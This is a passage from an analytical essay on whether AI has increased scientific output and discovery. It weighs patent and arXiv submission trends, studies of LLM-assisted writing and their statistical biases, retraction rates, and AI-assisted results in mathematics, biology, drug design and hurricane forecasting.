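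Patent applications of all kinds, by contrast, rose 6% in 2025 to a record 3.9 million, the fastest increase in nearly a decade (WIPO, 2026). In 2010 the total was just under 2 million, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*. Fitting Dolgonosov's equation to this series would show no plateau.

Much of the difference comes from China. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) puts Chinese applications at 1.9 million, almost half of the world total. China files about 4 international (PCT) applications for every 100 domestic ones, compared with 21 in the United States and 23 in Japan, according to WIPO. Seeking protection abroad costs more, so PCT filings probably leave out more of the minor inventions. That makes them the better measure of valuable inventions, so the plateau deserves some weight.

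The flat total of PCT patent filings is the sum of opposite national trends, so it doesn't look like a single worldwide limit. In 2025 filings rose by 5.3% in China and 4.9% in South Korea. They fell by 3.0% in the United States, 1.8% in Germany and 1.0% in Japan, the third annual fall in a row for each country. Semiconductors were among the fastest-growing large fields that year, up 6.1%, although Dolgonosov writes that the physical limits of silicon and the energy needs of chip factories already severely restrict patenting in microelectronics. Biotechnology filings fell by 3.9%.

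Filings also depend on what companies and countries choose to patent, and where. Microsoft's published PCT applications dropped from 1,237 to 554 in a year, while those of the Indian company Jio Platforms rose from 87 to 1,058. India's total patent applications grew by 37.5% in 2025, according to Xinhua, but its PCT applications fell by 32.4%. These opposite changes are unlikely to both reflect how productive Indian inventors were.

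Dolgonosov doesn't expect the plateau to last. He argues that AI came into wide use only after the plateau had formed, and that filings will rise again as engineers adopt AI, until they reach a new ceiling. Another technological breakthrough would then start the next rise. So far PCT filings have not picked up, growing by less than 1% in both 2024 and 2025. The 6% rise in all applications might be an early sign of renewed growth. WIPO's director general mentions AI among the things speeding up innovation, but the agency's figures don't show how many applications AI helped to produce.

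This expectation weakens the model as a forecast. Dolgonosov estimates the ceiling from the height of the plateau, so he can do this only after growth has stopped. If each ceiling can be followed by a higher one, the equation can describe a pause but doesn't show whether growth has ended for good.

In a more general version, $a$, $b$ and $c$ all increase with the stock of knowledge. If the brake and the losses together outgrow the autocatalysis, the plateau is temporary and research eventually dies out. In Dolgonosov's computed example, this takes about 2.1 million units of time, which would be more than eight million years with the four-year unit from the patent fit. He notes that the data needed to set this version's parameters don't exist yet.

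He cites preprints as evidence that AI has already restarted growth in science. He reports that the preprint server arXiv received about 22,000 papers in 2020 and about 34,000 in 2024, with a dip in between that he attributes to the pandemic. These totals come from a third-party website and are far too low. arXiv counted 20,569 new submissions in September 2024 alone, and at that pace it would pass his total for the whole year in less than two months. The dip and the size of the jump are therefore unreliable. He didn't fit the equation to these numbers, so the error doesn't affect his parameters.

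### One S-curve after another

If growth stops and restarts, a single S-curve is the wrong shape. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe the history of AI as a sum of several:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

Each term is one wave, where $a_i$ is the total the wave adds, $m_i$ is the year it grows fastest, and $w_i$ is how long it lasts. The starting value is $a_0$. A new wave can begin before the last one has finished, so the total need not stop growing between them.

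They fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and found three waves:

| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems added by the end of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

The third wave is deep learning, the training of large neural networks that today's AI systems depend on. Jin and colleagues expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough comes first. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

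The three waves fit far better than the simpler curves. They scored 169 on a measure like the one Bornmann and colleagues used, where lower is better, compared with 371 for a single logistic curve and 444 for an exponential. This is good evidence that AI has developed in bursts, but not that the present burst is about to end, because another curve did practically as well, also scoring 169. This was the log-periodic power law, which economists have used to model financial bubbles. It describes growth that speeds up, with oscillations, towards a breaking point at a finite date. For all AI systems together, a wave that is about to slow down and growth that is still accelerating therefore fit the data about equally well.

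The forecast also extrapolates from data that end in 2023, a year before the third wave's supposed midpoint. The fitted curve gives about 690 systems for that wave by then, so well over half of its total of 1,665 is extrapolated.

As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its growth peaks at almost the same time, around the end of 2024. The curve implies that the number of papers added each year should have grown by only about 7% a year from 2023 to 2025, far below the 25.2% that *KnowMe Paper Radar* reported for all computer science preprints. The two categories aren't the same, but computer science preprints should not have grown this fast if the wave of AI research was at its peak.

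They also found that the number of internet users and the number of transistors on graphics chips will level off after 2035, which would limit the data and computing power available for training. The trend in internet users is weak support, because it has to level off once nearly everyone is online, whatever happens to AI.

A series of S-curves doesn't have to level off as a whole. If waves came at regular intervals and each was larger than the last by the same factor, the total would grow exponentially in the long run, even though each wave ended. The fitted figures for AI show faster growth than that. The second wave was about 4 times as large as the first, and the third would be 26 times as large as the second, while the time between midpoints shrank from 36 years to 31. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out, as happened with the previous two. Their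 forecast of a slowdown in the 2030s therefore holds only if nothing replaces deep learning.

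## Does the surge in papers since 2023 mean more knowledge?

Whatever is happening to knowledge, the number of preprints has not levelled off. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports how many papers arXiv, the largest preprint server, received in three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. If a monthly count grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ in $t$ years, its average doubling time is

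$$T = t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

| Period | Average growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to September 2024 | 9.6% a year | 7.6 years |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | 40% a year | 2.1 years |

In September 2026, arXiv received 63% more papers than the roughly 24,700 it would have received at the earlier pace. In October it received a record 42,152, despite a new cap on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%.

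The total number of preprints is growing more slowly than the number submitted each month. The total was 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026, according to arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026). At September's pace, a year of submissions would add about 16% to that. The total matches the number of papers available on the site, apart from 2,431 that arXiv took over from elsewhere, so rejected papers don't seem to inflate these statistics.

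More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, especially if authors split one finding across several papers. Boboris writes that submissions per author are rising sharply at open repositories, so part of the growth comes from the same people writing more. Avasthi (2026) argues that the extra papers can be real science, since someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days instead of months. That is possible, but submissions per author would also rise if people had only become faster at writing.

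### Not every archive has doubled

The surge is uneven across servers and subjects. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) states that these two servers, which cover biology and medicine, have yet to see the "deluge" that other archives report, although AI-assisted submissions are increasing. According to Avasthi, arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, three times the growth of the server as a whole.

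The databases that cover journals in all fields have grown much more steadily, by about 5% a year in the NCSES count. That series ends in 2024, just before the steepest rise at arXiv, but even a doubling at arXiv, though very large for computer science, is a modest change for science as a whole. The excess over arXiv's earlier trend is about 15,600 papers a month, or 188,000 a year. If every one of those extra preprints became a journal article, they would add about 5% to the 3.53 million articles counted for 2024, or roughly one year of ordinary growth.

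*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates that LLM use is common in biomedical research, but fewer papers acknowledge it. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Abrishami finds that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Counting only the papers that acknowledge LLM use would probably miss most LLM-assisted writing.

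So LLMs can become common in a field's writing without doubling its preprints. A likely reason is that writing is a smaller share of the work in fields that depend on experiments than in fields where a researcher can run the whole study on a computer.

### How much more LLM users write

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tried to measure the effect on individual researchers. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities. They left out the core AI subfields, where output was growing fast anyway.

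The method has four steps:

1. Abstracts from before 2023 show how often human authors use each word.
2. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, rewrites those abstracts, which shows how often an LLM uses each word.
3. A detector compares each later abstract with both patterns and flags it if its score for LLM use passes a threshold.
4. An author counts as an adopter from the first flagged paper onwards. A statistical model then compares the change in that author's monthly output with the change for similar authors who have no flagged papers.

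Adopters' output rose substantially in all three repositories, relative to non-adopters:

| Repository | All adopters | Asian names, Asian institutions | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | between the other two |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

Names and institutions are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if LLMs mainly make it easier to write in English. If they mainly produced ideas or analysed data, the gains would probably differ less between these groups. The gains therefore seem to come more from easier writing than from faster discovery.

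The data also end in June 2024, before arXiv's recent doubling and before AI agents could carry out much of a computational study. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later models to have far larger effects. Those effects might also be of a different kind, because agents can run the analysis as well as polish the text.

### How the detection method can create a gain

Dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper probably inflates these estimates, because adoption then always falls in a month when the author submitted a paper.

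Suppose a researcher submits 2.4 papers a year at random times, or 0.2 a month, and LLMs don't change this rate. The month of the first flagged paper contains that paper plus an average of 0.2 others. A year that begins with that month therefore contains 3.4 papers on average, and output appears to have risen by 42%. Starting the count a month later would remove this distortion, but it would not correct for researchers whose output is rising for some other reason, such as a new grant. They submit more papers that the detector could flag, so they are more likely to become "adopters" just as their output goes up.

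The comparison group may have the opposite problem, because it includes people who left research in 2023. They wrote nothing that the detector could flag, so they count as non-adopters, and their falling output makes the adopters look more productive.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a critique that tested the dating rule with simulations and placebo tests. Output appeared to rise by similar amounts after "adoption" even when LLM use had no effect. The method would therefore report a gain whether or not LLMs raise output, so the critique doesn't show that they leave it unchanged. Kusumegi and colleagues write that they have not established cause and effect, and that the date of adoption may depend on productivity. They also got a positive result with other detectors and thresholds, but those changes would not remove a bias caused by the dating rule.

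bioRxiv offers a rough check. If LLMs raised adopters' output by half and most biologists now use them, submissions there should have risen steeply. openRxiv gives no counts, and it might not call an increase of a third a deluge, but its description fits a smaller gain better.

Total submissions can be counted without knowing who adopted LLMs or when, so arXiv's jump above its old trend is better evidence that AI has multiplied papers than the author-level estimates are. The jump isn't proof, since the number of people doing AI research has also grown, but few other causes could double submissions to a 35-year-old archive in two years.

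### Polished writing and good research

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. They judged quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. It also appeared with other features of style, including promotional language.

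This is good evidence that editors can no longer use polish as a quick sign of a careful author. It is weaker evidence that LLM-assisted papers are worse. The reversal compares ornate LLM-assisted papers with plainer ones, so we can infer little from it about how the average LLM-assisted paper compares with the average human-written one. Perhaps careful authors edit an LLM's prose until it is plain, and careless authors don't. In that case, ornate prose would be a sign of a careless author.

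A study of economists, sociologists and psychologists found no loss of quality among users of generative AI, judging by the journals they published in. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, writing in ProMarket in January 2026, identified users by words such as "delve" and "meticulous", which became much more common after ChatGPT's release. They matched each user with non-users who had almost identical records in 2021. Users published 15% more papers than their matches in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. Their papers also appeared in journals with impact factors that were 1.3% higher in 2023 and 2.0% higher in 2024. (An impact factor is the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive. The study used 2019 values throughout.) Output rose most for early-career researchers and for authors outside English-speaking countries.

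The productivity figures have a problem similar to the one in the Science paper. Suppose researchers all write two papers a year on average, at random times, and each paper has a one-in-five chance of containing a telltale word, regardless of AI use. Researchers who happen to write more that year are more likely to use such a word at least once. Those flagged as AI users would then average 2.8 papers and the others 1.6, even though AI had no effect. Matching researchers on their 2021 records doesn't prevent this, because the difference arises afterwards.

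The finding on journals is less exposed to this bias, since writing more papers doesn't automatically get them into better journals. But referees may be responding to more polished writing. Filimonovic and colleagues mention the concern that referees do not yet recognise all the ways AI can compromise a paper. And if a journal publishes a fixed number of articles a year, AI users can gain space only when others lose it. This shift would be fairer to authors who struggle with English, but it would not increase the amount of research in the journal.

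LLMs may also help researchers find earlier work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 papers in health informatics, links LLM-assisted writing to a more focused presentation, broader citation of related work and authors from more parts of the world. But a longer or more varied reference list is weak evidence of wider reading when an LLM can write it. openRxiv names large numbers of fabricated references as one sign that authors have not checked AI output.

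Kusumegi and colleagues have better evidence on reading, from 246 million visits to arXiv papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Afterwards, visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to visitors from Google. They also turned to newer papers and less-cited ones. Microsoft chose the date, so this comparison doesn't depend on when an author submitted a paper. It suggests AI search widened what people read, which should help research, but it doesn't show that they discovered more as a result.

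### AI as a research method

So far, researchers have used AI mostly as a writing aid, for example to improve a paragraph, which makes papers easier to write. Many studies of "AI in science" instead measure the use of AI to collect or analyse data, which may produce new results, such as a neural network's prediction of a protein's shape.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in Nature in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for AI methods in 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its results against the judgments of human experts. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the AI methods, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, were in use long before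 ChatGPT.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Larger teams sharing the credit don't explain the gap, because AI papers had 19% fewer authors on average. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of giving a scientist AI, because people in well-equipped, productive groups are more likely to try new methods, and someone who writes many papers has more chances to write one that uses AI. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage also held among scientists with similar early careers. That rules out some of these explanations, though such scientists can still differ in ambition, funding or choice of subject.

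The same study found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. A language model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is roughly the diameter of the region their points cover. This extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and it was smaller in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

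Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of the topics that scientists study collectively, but their measurement doesn't establish that. It compares AI papers with other papers, and since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, the literature as a whole could cover as much ground as ever. Any single method suits some problems better than others, so papers that rely on electron microscopes would probably also cover less ground than all the rest. It is more worrying that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, while a topic's original impact and its funding priority explain almost none of the pattern. If more scientists choose problems based on the data available, questions with little data may get less attention, even as output rises.

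Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration in a larger collection of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. They used an LLM to extract the sentences about methods from each abstract and judge whether the methods involved AI. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a larger share of AI-based work than of other work, by about 20 percentage points. By 2024, AI methods appeared in 10.7% of works that reported a method in the physical sciences and engineering, but in only 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. These figures are probably underestimates, because abstracts leave out many methods. In a sample of articles from the journal PLOS One, 7.6% mentioned AI methods in the full text, but only 2.1% did so in the abstract.

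### Retractions and the spread of chatbots

Castro-Torres and colleagues also compared retraction rates, after adjusting for language, year and type of publication. Their summary describes the rates for AI-based work as substantially higher, but the results by field are mixed:

| Domain | Fields where AI-based work had the highest retraction rate |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | All |
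| Health sciences | All except veterinary science |
| Life sciences | 6 of 10 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4 of 17 |

In dentistry, which had one of the smallest gaps in the health sciences, 0.92 per 1,000 works using AI methods were retracted, compared with 0.44 per 1,000 using other methods. The gaps were widest in the social sciences, where retractions reached 12.3 per 1,000 in education. Castro-Torres and colleagues note that the most affected fields tend to use AI methods that others developed.

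This is a reason to be more cautious about AI-based results in those fields. But even at a rate of 12.3 per 1,000, nearly 99% of the works have not been retracted, so removing retracted papers would hardly change the growth in output. A retraction rate also depends on how hard people look for errors, though greater visibility explains at most part of the gap, because the gap was even larger among works with at least one citation. Publishers also sometimes withdraw hundreds of papers at once after uncovering a single fraudulent operation. The data are about research methods up to 2024, so they cannot show whether papers that LLMs helped to write are less reliable. Many errors in papers from 2025 and 2026 will take years to discover.

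Chatbots seem to have spread more evenly across disciplines than earlier kinds of AI. *This Time Is Different* (2026) measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every field has an equal share of the papers and 1 when a single field has them all. Papers that mention ready-made generative tools such as ChatGPT scored 0.451, compared with 0.656 for papers that mention the underlying algorithms. The papers that mention tools also had fewer authors, 3.05 on average compared with 4.32, and were about half as likely to include a computer scientist.

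The study interprets this as wider access to AI for researchers without technical training. But it finds papers by searching titles and abstracts for names such as "ChatGPT", so it counts someone who writes an essay on ChatGPT in schools as a user and misses someone who has ChatGPT draft a chemistry paper but doesn't mention it. Essays of that kind also need fewer authors than laboratory work. The more even spread therefore partly reflects researchers writing about AI rather than using it. Castro-Torres and colleagues counted mentions and uses separately, and found that mentions outnumbered uses throughout in the social sciences and humanities.

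The amount of AI-written text in a field may be a poor measure of AI's contribution to knowledge there. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, LLM-written text spread more slowly in mathematics abstracts on arXiv than in those of other fields. Mathematics was also one of only two fields where Castro-Torres and colleagues found no clear exponential growth in AI methods. Yet it became one of the fields where AI contributed most, with AI systems settling famous open problems in 2026.

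### Counting results instead of papers

To tell whether more papers mean more knowledge, someone would have to count the new results in them. The number of papers arXiv receives grew by a factor of 1.96 between September 2024 and September 2026. The number with a new, correct result rose if the share of papers containing one is still more than 51% of what it was. For example, if 60% of papers had such a result in 2024, the number of such papers rose if more than about 31% did in 2026.

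A fairly small study could measure this. Researchers could draw 400 papers at random from each month and restate their main claims in the same plain style, without dates or authors' names, so that polish and reputation wouldn't influence the experts judging them. The experts would then decide whether each claim was already known when the paper appeared and whether the evidence supports it. With 400 papers, the estimated share with new, supported claims would usually be within about five percentage points of the true share, close enough to tell 60% from 31%. Papers that report the same finding would have to count as one, because otherwise splitting a result into three papers would look like progress.

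The number of papers that pass peer review is a poor substitute for such a study. If a conference accepts about the same share of submissions every year, acceptances double when submissions do, whatever the papers contain. A journal with room for a fixed number of articles publishes the same number even when the research improves. Citations have also become harder to interpret because LLMs now help choose the references.

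The sample would have its own weaknesses. Experts often disagree about what is new, and checking experimental results properly means repeating some of the experiments, which costs far more than reading papers. A simple count also gives a small improvement the same weight as the solution of a famous problem. Judges could also rate importance, but major results need a separate count because they are so rare that a sample of 400 papers might not include any.

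Finding out whether AI caused a change would take an experiment. A funder could give an advanced research agent to a randomly chosen half of its applicants, then have experts judge both groups' results two years later without knowing who had the agent. Because chance would decide who got it and when, a busy month or a new grant could not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

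## Has AI raised the rate of discovery?

AI has made the biggest difference in mathematics. Results are also easiest to count there, because mathematicians list open problems years in advance and a computer can check many of the proofs. There is much less evidence from laboratories, and MIT has disavowed the study that once seemed to provide the best evidence.

### Three theorems in two weeks

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A known formula estimates how many primes lie below any number $x$. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. For example, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$, and the estimate would be off by at most a few trillion, or roughly one part in ten billion.

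On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, which began in a simpler area of mathematics and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

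Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem compares the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square grid of numbers. Both add up products of entries, with one entry from each row and column, which makes about 2.4 quintillion products for a 20-by-20 grid. In the determinant, half of the products carry a minus sign, which allows a shortcut with only a few thousand multiplications. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut and that the work of computing it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s. AI systems wrote both proofs, which count as one discovery.

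On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If $\sqrt{-5}$ is allowed, 6 equals both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each kind of class group occurs.

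Few people expected this so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes.

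### Hundreds of results in one release

Famous theorems are too rare to give a rate. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more useful because it covered 372 open problems and the company disclosed how many it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems tried at about 4,000, so the model succeeded on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

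Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, with little human help. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Alpöge, by contrast, spent months on the Riemann hypothesis.

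One of the strongest results was a weaker form of that hypothesis, which limits the error in the prime estimate to about $x^{7/8}$. Below $10^{24}$, this limit still allows an error of about 5%. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release already cite the result, but Alpöge's proof superseded it six weeks later.

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticises OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 documents, some with errors serious enough for a retraction. Counting documents would therefore almost double the number of discoveries. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. But the number of results is still large if we count only those that came with a complete Lean proof, which were about 42% of the total, or roughly 156.

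Kang and colleagues listed 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960. OpenAI's release included results on 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open ones. The two lists aren't directly comparable, because AI systems drew up the list of 500, and some of the 90 results may cover only special cases. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by differences in how the problems were selected.

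### Erdős problems solved per month

The nearest thing to a monthly series comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public list of them. Bloom's list showed 111 problems moving from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. A tracking page called *Erdős problems in the AI era* covers the months since then:

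| Period | Problems newly marked as solved |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 17 per quarter on average |
| October to December 2025 | 52 |
| January to March 2026 | 44 |
| April to June 2026 | 44 |
| July to September 2026 | 31 |

The pace over those last twelve months was about 2.6 times the earlier pace, but it fell during the year. Monthly counts ranged from 28 in October 2025 and January 2026 to 3 in November and June.

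These numbers are a poor guide to the speed of AI-assisted mathematics. The dates show when someone updated the list. The tracking page has no new solutions for the first 17 days of October 2026, although OpenAI's release had just solved many Erdős problems at once. Some of the "solutions" are also old. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding a lost proof is useful, but it doesn't count as a discovery here.

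People's behaviour changed too. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, which attracted keen amateurs, so part of the rise would probably have happened even with weaker AI. Some experts have since stopped working on the problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen, told Quanta that there was no longer any point. If AI solves a problem that Alon would otherwise have solved, the total is no higher than it would have been without AI.

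The count also gives every problem equal weight, so it can fall while the solved problems get harder. A fixed list of hard problems avoids this. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting open problems for an Epoch AI test, each worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October.

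That is a quarter of the list in under three months, and these problems had been open for at least thirty years. If people had always solved a quarter of such problems every three months, fewer than one in 300 would have stayed open for even five years. The rate must therefore have risen enormously. This is better evidence of a rise than the monthly count, but it doesn't show how long the higher rate will last.

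The rise also depends on who is trying and how much they spend. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%). OpenAI's unreleased model accounts for many of the other solutions.

The average age at which problems are solved can't replace these counts, because it rises when AI clears a backlog of old problems. If mathematicians prove ten five-year-old conjectures in a year, also proving the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis would raise the average from 5 years to about 20.

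### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, evidence from a laboratory seemed equally clear. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described 1,018 scientists at a large American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times. Teams with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and their work led to 17% more new product prototypes.

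The paper described the kind of experiment needed to answer this question, and well-known economists praised it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's removal from arXiv. Since nobody has shown that the data were real, the figures should not be used even as a rough guess.

A narrower piece of evidence is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on standard biology tasks. Of those who could use LLMs, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference well within chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and novices struggle with manual technique as much as with ideas, so experts with current models might gain far more.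 But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that answers biology questions well will speed up laboratory work.

### What AlphaFold changed

The best evidence from working scientists concerns AlphaFold. Biologists used to need months or years of experiments to find a protein's structure, and by 2022 they had determined about 200,000. Google DeepMind then released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Many of these are proteins that nobody has studied, and some of the predictions are unreliable, so knowledge of proteins grew less than a thousandfold.

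According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new protein structures determined by experiment. Those structures were also more likely to differ from known ones. AlphaFold could plausibly cause the increase, since a predicted shape helps crystallographers interpret X-ray data that would otherwise be ambiguous.

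I would expect the true effect to be smaller.

Laboratories chose whether to adopt AlphaFold, and ambitious ones with many projects probably adopted it sooner. Still, experimental structures are real results, so they are stronger evidence than the higher paper counts of scientists who use AI.

Agrawal and colleagues consider AlphaFold an unusually strong case because biology has plentiful data to learn from. They expect smaller gains in fields such as physics, where progress often depends on rare observations that don't fit existing theory.

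### A drug that reached its final trials

Medicine shows how much of an early gain in research lasts to the end. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut the time it takes to design a drug from ten years to months. Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the AI-designed drugs furthest along in development. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule, and had a drug candidate after about 18 months.

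In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With fewer than 20 patients in each of these groups, the difference is uncertain. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received the drug on 9 September 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

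So AI may have saved a few years at the design stage of a process that will still take about a decade. One drug is not enough to show that the rate of discovery has risen. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, and if AI has helped researchers find more good drugs each year, that number should rise in the 2030s.

### A day's gain in hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting has a long record of measured progress, so AI's contribution can be compared with the earlier pace. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimated that forecasts in general had been gaining about one day of lead time per decade. By that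 standard, the model's improvement equals roughly ten years of ordinary progress in a single step.

It has also done well in live use. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that its predictions of storms' paths beat the official American forecasts by up to 30% at five days. Its predictions of storms' strength only matched the official ones.

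This clearly improves what forecasters can do, but it is less clear that anyone understands hurricanes better as a result. The gain may also be hard to repeat. The model learned from some 45 years of weather records and about 5,000 past storms, just as AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had collected since the 1970s. In both cases, AI got far more out of data that had taken decades to gather. A second gain of the same size may need new data, which will not arrive any faster than before.

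### A lasting rise or a single harvest

In mathematics too, AI might have permanently raised the rate at which people solve problems, or it might be working through a limited supply of problems that suit it. Its successes so far tend to be on suitable problems. Quanta notes that most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where LLMs do better than in other areas. All Erdős problems are also precisely stated, so an AI system can tell when it has an answer. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

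Using AI to solve open problems could even reduce later discoveries. On 3 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gave this warning about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, with some quantity becoming infinite. An answer would hardly change weather forecasts, so most of the problem's value lay in the methods mathematicians would develop while working on it. Tao feared that the problem might stop producing such advances if AI solved it. OpenAI announced a solution five days later, according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026).

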